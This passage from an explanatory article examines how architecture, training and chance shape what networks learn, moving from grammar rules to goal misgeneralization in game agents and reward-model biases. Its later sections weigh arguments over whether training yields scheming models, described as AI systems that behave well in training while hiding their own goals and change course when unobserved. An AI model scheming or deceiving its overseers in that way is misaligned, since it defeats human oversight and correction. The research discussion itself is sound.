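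All the networks had about 200,000 weights and were trained as language models on the same sentences, without grammatical trees. DuSell and Cotterell measured the probability that a network would write the whole question exactly as each rule requires. The ordinary transformer averaged 0.5% for the hierarchical rule and 11% for the linear rule. The transformer with the stack averaged 32% for the hierarchical rule and 2% for the linear rule.

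This is much better evidence for an effect of the architecture than a comparison between studies, but it comes from five runs per design, and results varied widely across the runs with the stack. The benefit also depended on the kind of stack. A simpler stack lowered the probability of starting the question with the correct auxiliary from 65% to 33%. On the tense task, the best stack raised the probability of the correct main verb from 15% to 48%, but the linear rule remained slightly more likely.

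### A hundred copies of BERT

Artificial sentences with two carefully balanced rules might exaggerate the role of chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen provide a useful check, because they trained 100 copies of BERT on ordinary sentence pairs that nobody had selected to be ambiguous. The copies did almost equally well on familiar data but scored from 0% to 66% on pairs that swap subject and object.

The copies were also far more alike at the start than 100 random networks would be, because they all began with the same pretrained BERT weights. They differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top that chose the answer. McCoy, Min and Linzen expect more variation if BERT's pretraining is repeated with different seeds.

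The test pairs target the assumption that one sentence follows from another if it uses only that other sentence's words. This shortcut works well on the training data, but it gives the same answer when subject and object are swapped. The copies averaged 19% accuracy on the swapped pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so most relied on the shortcut to some degree. Their answers on familiar data were a poor guide to how much, since any two copies agreed on 93.1% of them.

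Not all unfamiliar sentences produced this spread. All 100 copies scored between 0% and 4% when they had to identify that a passive sentence such as "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply "The senators helped the managers". A soft preference can therefore lead to very consistent behavior, but the researchers had to run the test to find out which sentences would produce it.

### Constraints that hold for all weights

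With an exact constraint, some behavior on unfamiliar inputs is predictable before training. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, the source of the earlier block-pushing results, includes a short proof. In Wang's setup, a network turns a scene s into an internal vector E(s). From the scene and an action a, it then predicts the vector F(s, a) for the next scene, s′. The network is built so that rotating the scene and the action by g multiplies all these vectors by a matrix R, which rotates them without changing their length. The prediction error in the rotated scene is then

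F(gs, ga) − E(gs′) = R F(s, a) − R E(s′) = R [F(s, a) − E(s′)]

This is the original error vector after a rotation, so it has the same length. The argument doesn't depend on the values of the weights, so it holds for every seed, with any optimizer, and at every point in training.

Wang trained networks on a limited range of orientations and compared their error at the worst unfamiliar orientation with their error at familiar ones. The ratio was 1.00 for the equivariant networks, as proved. For larger networks without the constraint, it was typically 12.7 in a two-dimensional task and 17.2 in a three-dimensional one. Adding rotated copies of the training data reduced it to between 1.06 and 1.46. Training can therefore teach most of the symmetry if the data cover it, but only approximately.

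In question formation, the architecture allows both rules, so the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Another million examples that fit both rules would not distinguish between them, and the rule the network learns can change with the objective, the length of training or the random seed. It is similarly uncertain which goal an agent will learn when its training experience fits more than one. But if the architecture makes one of the rules impossible, changing these training conditions cannot make the network learn it.

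Agreement between seeds doesn't show that an architecture imposes a rule. Petty and Frank's ten transformers agreed almost perfectly on the linear rule, and someone who saw only those runs could easily have concluded that transformers can't learn the other one. But a different objective and longer training reversed the result. A proof that covers all possible weights rules out such a reversal.

An exact constraint can still guarantee quite little. Equivariance makes the error equal at every orientation but doesn't make it small. In Wang's three-dimensional task, the squared error at every orientation was about 43% of the error from predicting no change. The guarantee also holds only if the world has the same symmetry. If a table is tilted, a block slides differently depending on the direction of the push, and a network that treats all directions alike will make mistakes. When Wang gradually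 broke the symmetry of a simulated world, the equivariant network's error on unfamiliar orientations rose, but it stayed below the unconstrained network's even when the symmetry was more than half broken.

An engineer can write down exactly how a network's answer should change when its input is rotated, and build that into every layer. No transformation this simple separates the two grammatical rules for questions. The tree networks came closest to having one of the rules built in, but they could still learn either.

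## Predicting the goals of trained agents

Different goals, like different rules, can fit a network's training equally well. In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent learns to act, for example in a video game. Training rewards certain outcomes and changes the network's weights so that its actions earn more reward. If two goals lead to the same actions throughout training, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either one. When the agent later pursues the unintended goal competently in a new situation, researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

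*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers found the same pattern in three other environments.

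| Environment | In training | In the test | The agent's behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow line anywhere | Yellow gem and red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

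In CoinRun, changing the training data changed the agent's goal. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin much less often.

The training objective matters too. The CoinRun network has two outputs on top of the same convolutional layers: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest at the end wall, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly change it. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there, although the critic rated the spot just before the wall higher. The actor and critic were trained on the same levels and shared most of the network, but they had learned different proxies for the coin.

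To separate a wrong goal from mere incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. Either the agent is pursuing some reward R, or it is a "device" d that reacts to what is in front of it by fixed rules:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each reward or device. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the first number is larger on average but the agent earns little of the intended reward. In a small grid world, paths that led to the goal's old location were millions of times more probable under the first explanation. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route fit the second explanation slightly better. The researchers built these paths by hand because the sums are intractable in large environments such as CoinRun.

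*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) conjectures that which goal an agent learns depends mostly on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, since almost every realistic task has goals that coincide in training and diverge later. The paper expects agents to prefer goals that depend on simpler features or bring more frequent rewards. But all its game experiments used the same basic architecture, so they could not test how much the architecture contributes. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals* (2022) adds random effects, such as the starting weights, to the list of causes.

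### One network with several goals

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of the cheese-maze agents. During training, the cheese had been somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the upper right. They collected about 5,000 new mazes in which the agent had to choose at some point between the cheese and the upper-right corner.

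A maze-solving agent reached the cheese in about 71% of mazes, so the prediction that it had only learned to go to one corner would usually have been wrong. Three distances in the maze predicted whether it would choose the cheese or the corner with 82.4% accuracy. Cheese that looked closer in the image of the maze attracted the agent more, even when the walking distance was the same. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

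They also found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the cheese. Replacing the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's preferred move at the point of choice in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the figure was 11%. Raising a single value in one channel often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, though some places were hard to reach this way. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

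### Colors, seeds and earlier training

Agents may choose the yellow gem over the red line because of how they detect yellow, even though the choice looks like a preference for color over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) arrived at this explanation in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, after training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow combines red and green, so the agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green grid.

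Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Most of these agents chose a yellow gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over the gem. This would make sense if some agents relied on the image's green channel and others on its red channel, because a green line doesn't appear in the red channel. With plain black backgrounds, a new set of agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. Their preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the gem over the red line.

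Of 512 agents trained with different random seeds to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

An agent's training history also affects its goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find one colored shape in a maze, or first one and then another. They then had each agent choose between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score per object was enough to predict which object an agent would choose more often. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, although the agents had never had to choose between objects in training.

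Agents often kept their goals from the first stage after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on an object raises those values until the sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4, all values start at zero and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A red diamond is then worth 2, so training on it adds only 1 to red and 1 to diamond. The agent now values a cross at 2 and a diamond at 1, so it will tend to choose a blue cross over a blue diamond, although its latest training rewarded diamonds.

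The full model lets some features count for more than others. One set of 57 fitted parameters described 298 agents, including some whose training mazes also contained a worthless second object. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, the model predicted the choices of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences.

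In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than color, which Brown and Young attribute to the inductive biases of convolutional networks. But Langosco and colleagues also trained convolutional agents with the same algorithm, and those agents followed color, so convolution alone can't explain both results. How the objects are drawn, the image size or how colors are encoded may matter more.

### Changing only the architecture

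No published experiment appears to have changed only an agent's architecture and then measured which goal it learned. *SimBa* (2024) replaced an ordinary MLP with a network designed to favor simple functions, which improved the scores of several reinforcement learning algorithms, but it measured the agents' performance, not their goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did measure the goal, by checking how often a mouse in a maze reached the corner instead of the cheese, but it varied the training method and the mix of levels rather than the architecture.

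The closest evidence comes from image classifiers rather than agents. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained an MLP, a ResNet and a vision transformer on pictures in which color, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They tested the networks on pictures in which these cues disagreed. All three architectures relied mainly on color, with little variation across ten random seeds, although the ResNet also picked up some of the other cues.

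Scimeca and colleagues conclude that networks' preference for some cues over others depends on the cues rather than the architecture. They also find that networks relying on the preferred cues take up much more of weight space, as the volume hypothesis would suggest. However, the three architectures they tested could share a bias, so finding the same preference in all three doesn't show that architecture is irrelevant.

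*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small experiment in which changing the architecture changed which rule a network learned. In 4,000 training images, stars appeared only in the upper right or lower left quarter and moons only in the other two, so a network could tell them apart by shape or by location. When tested on shapes placed anywhere, an MLP scored 51.0%, about the same as guessing, while a convolutional network scored 100%. The convolutional network averaged each feature over the whole image before its last layer, which removed nearly all information about location. The researchers could identify the unwanted rule in advance and choose an architecture that made it almost impossible to learn.

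### The counting argument about scheming

The most disputed predictions about goals concern future AI systems. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, in order to pursue goals of its own. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examines the reasons to expect such models. One of them is a counting argument:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
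2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward.
3. Among the possible models that earn high reward, more are therefore schemers.
4. Other things being equal, training will therefore produce a schemer.

The second premise requires the model to plan beyond the current task, understand that it is in training, and be right that good behavior now will help its goal later. The step from the third line to the fourth is even weaker, because it infers a probability from the number of possibilities. In the threshold unit with the wider range of offsets, for example, the two constant functions are together three times as probable as the eight functions of the AND and OR types.

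Carlsmith puts more trust in what he calls the hazy version of the counting argument, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something counts against it. Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, is aware of its situation, and has been pretrained and then trained on human feedback over long, varied, real-world tasks.

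In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument. It says that there are more ways to memorize training data than to generalize from it, because a network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorizes can do anything on new inputs. By this argument, training should produce networks that fail on new data. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so a function picked uniformly at random from all those that fit the examples would get about 0.005% of new questions right, far fewer than real networks do.

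Belrose and Pope add that this isn't because networks can't memorize. In an experiment they cite, researchers deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5% on the same task. Belrose and Pope conclude that one can't treat all possible outcomes of training as equally likely, and they put the chance that scheming arises by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

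In a comment on the essay, Carlsmith accepts that the same reasoning would have given too much weight to memorization, but doubts that this makes the reasoning useless. If Bob eats out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, a Chinese restaurant is a good guess for someone who doesn't know his tastes. Evidence that Bob dislikes Chinese food would change that guess, but learning that he recently played golf, in a town with many more cinemas than golf courses, hardly would. Carlsmith therefore wants to know which bias of SGD explains why networks generalize, and whether the same bias makes schemers more or less likely.

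### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, whose earlier work Carlsmith draws on, objects that the parallel argument should count programs or settings of the weights, since many of them can compute the same function. If someone writes an endless program by tossing a coin for each bit, the probability of getting a program that needs n particular bits at the start is 2⁻ⁿ, whatever bits follow.

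If a general rule needs 20 bits and a program that memorizes the examples needs 40, the rule is 2²⁰ (about a million) times more probable. The many ways the memorizing program can treat new inputs don't change this ratio, because the bits after the rule can also take any value. This kind of counting correctly predicts that networks generalize.

Hubinger then applies it to schemers, assuming that all the models have the same knowledge of the world and the same method of planning and differ only in their goals. Suppose the intended goal takes a bits to specify, making a goal long-term takes l bits, and specifying which long-term goal it is takes another b bits. With a = 30, l = 10 and b = 25, the intended goal is 32 times as probable as any particular long-term goal. But there are 2²⁵ long-term goals, and their combined probability is 2⁻¹⁰, about a million times that of the intended goal. If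 l were 40 instead, the intended goal would be about a thousand times as probable as all the long-term goals combined.

The argument therefore depends on whether l is smaller than a, and nobody has measured either number in a neural network. In the same discussion, Belrose objects that we have no reason to expect arguments about random programs to apply to neural networks. Hubinger answers that the formal version is meant to prevent counting mistakes, and that real networks need not follow it exactly.

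Hubinger's correction is sound but limited. The function prior also counts settings of the weights, and random networks that fit their training data do much better on new inputs than functions chosen with equal probability would. This supports the first half of the argument, about memorization. Supporting the second half would require the same count for goals, as well as models that keep their goal separate from everything else they have learned.

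Belrose and Pope reject that separation. They see a goal as a description of how a system behaves, not a part that training fills in. The maze agent fits neither picture well. Researchers could redirect it by editing some of its internal values, but these were spread over many channels, gave only partial control and worked alongside other mechanisms.

### Whether schemers' goals are simpler

A separate argument starts from the assumption that SGD favors simple models. Many different goals would lead a model to scheme, so SGD could arrive at a very simple one, while a model that isn't a schemer needs a goal close to the intended one. This argument compares the complexity of individual goals instead of adding up their probabilities.

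Carlsmith doubts that schemers gain much from having simpler goals. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million weights, a millionth of the total. A schemer wouldn't save those weights, because it has to understand honesty to appear honest. A simpler goal could save weights only in how the model marks a concept as its goal. Even if the model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label could pick out any of them. At one weight per bit, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 of the model's trillion weights.

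Whether saving 50 weights is a small advantage depends on how SGD favors simplicity. Carlsmith finds it most plausible that simple models do well because they leave more weights free for other uses, in which case saving 50 hardly matters. But if each extra bit halved a model's probability, as in Hubinger's count, saving 50 bits would make a model 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times more likely.

A scheming model has to work out when to behave well and when to stop. This may require additional weights, and Carlsmith expects that disadvantage to outweigh the benefit of a simpler goal. If training very strongly favored simple goals, and "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, an agent trained only to collect gold coins should end up with that goal instead. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe, and in the maze experiments the learned goals were all closely related to something in the training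 mazes.

### What random networks can contribute

The evidence on random networks concerns functions from inputs to outputs, but in a simple game it may help predict a trained agent's goal. Random ReLU networks tend toward constant functions. Pressing "right" almost all the time is close to a constant function, while finding a coin requires different actions for different pictures.

The connection between the function prior and scheming is much looser. If an honest model and a schemer give identical answers to every training question, a prior can only distinguish them by what they would do on other inputs. A schemer always pursues the same goal, but its outputs change abruptly when it notices a chance to act freely. The function prior measures only how simple the input-output behavior is, not how simple the goal is, and a function with a short description can be very rare under that prior,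 as the parity function shows.

Belrose and Pope use this point to argue that trained networks are unlikely to scheme. They argue that networks favor functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, while a schemer would have to change its behavior completely in response to subtle signs that nobody is watching. The argument has some merit, but it is weak for trained language models because they have to learn many abrupt changes anyway. For example, a single "not" can reverse the correct answer to a question.

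### Starting from pretrained weights

A language model learns to predict a huge amount of text before it is trained as an agent, so its training as an agent starts from a model that already has preferences of its own, rather than from random weights. For this later training, developers often use a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model too.

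*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In an earlier comparison of two models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the top answers were still variations of "Freedom" for the Llama model and "Love" for the Gemma model.

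The two pretrained language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they assigned to these words. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from both, using the same data and settings for each, and found the difference surprisingly durable when they varied the source and amount of preference data.

The standard theory of this kind of training helps to explain why pretraining matters so much. If π(y|x) is the pretrained model's probability of answer y to question x, and r(x, y) is the reward, the ideal result of training is proportional to

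π(y|x) · exp(β r(x, y))

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. If the pretrained model finds one answer four times as likely as another and both earn the same reward, the ratio is still four to one afterwards. The pretrained model thus takes the place that the function prior had for random networks, and decides between answers that the reward leaves tied.

These results don't show what the architecture contributes, because Llama and Gemma differ in layout, training text and training details, and any of these could have produced the difference. Separating their effects would require training each layout on both collections of text.

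Pretraining also makes the order of training matter for scheming. Carlsmith discusses arguments in which a model first picks up a goal from its tasks and starts scheming to pursue it only later, once it understands its situation. Counting all the models that would earn high reward leaves out this path. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents kept their early goals, which makes this path somewhat more plausible, although the agents were small and showed no sign of scheming.

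### Goals that an architecture can exclude

An architecture can still rule out some goals before training starts, by limiting what an agent can remember, compute or distinguish. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had no memory. Each action depended only on the current image, so an agent could not set out to return to its starting point unless something in the image revealed where that was. But an agent's surroundings can serve as its memory. In the game with keys and chests, the screen displayed the keys the agent had already collected, and the agent sometimes tried to collect those too. A language model can similarly use its own earlier text as memory.

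A network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps in each pass. Belrose and Pope suggest that this makes the long chains of reasoning needed for scheming hard to learn. However, a model that writes out its reasoning can spread the work over thousands of passes.

Symmetry gives the most exact guarantees. Suppose an engineer builds the CoinRun agent so that mirroring the image always mirrors the action. If s is an image, a an action and m the mirror operation, then for any weights

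P(m(a) | m(s)) = P(a | s)

This agent must give left and right equal probability when an image is its own mirror image, so it could never learn to always go right. Shift symmetry would not have prevented an agent from learning this, because "go right" is the same answer wherever things are in the image. The mirrored design still allows other wrong goals. The agent could learn to look for a wall like the one next to the coin, which is roughly what the critic had learned to value, and the mistake would not show in the training levels.
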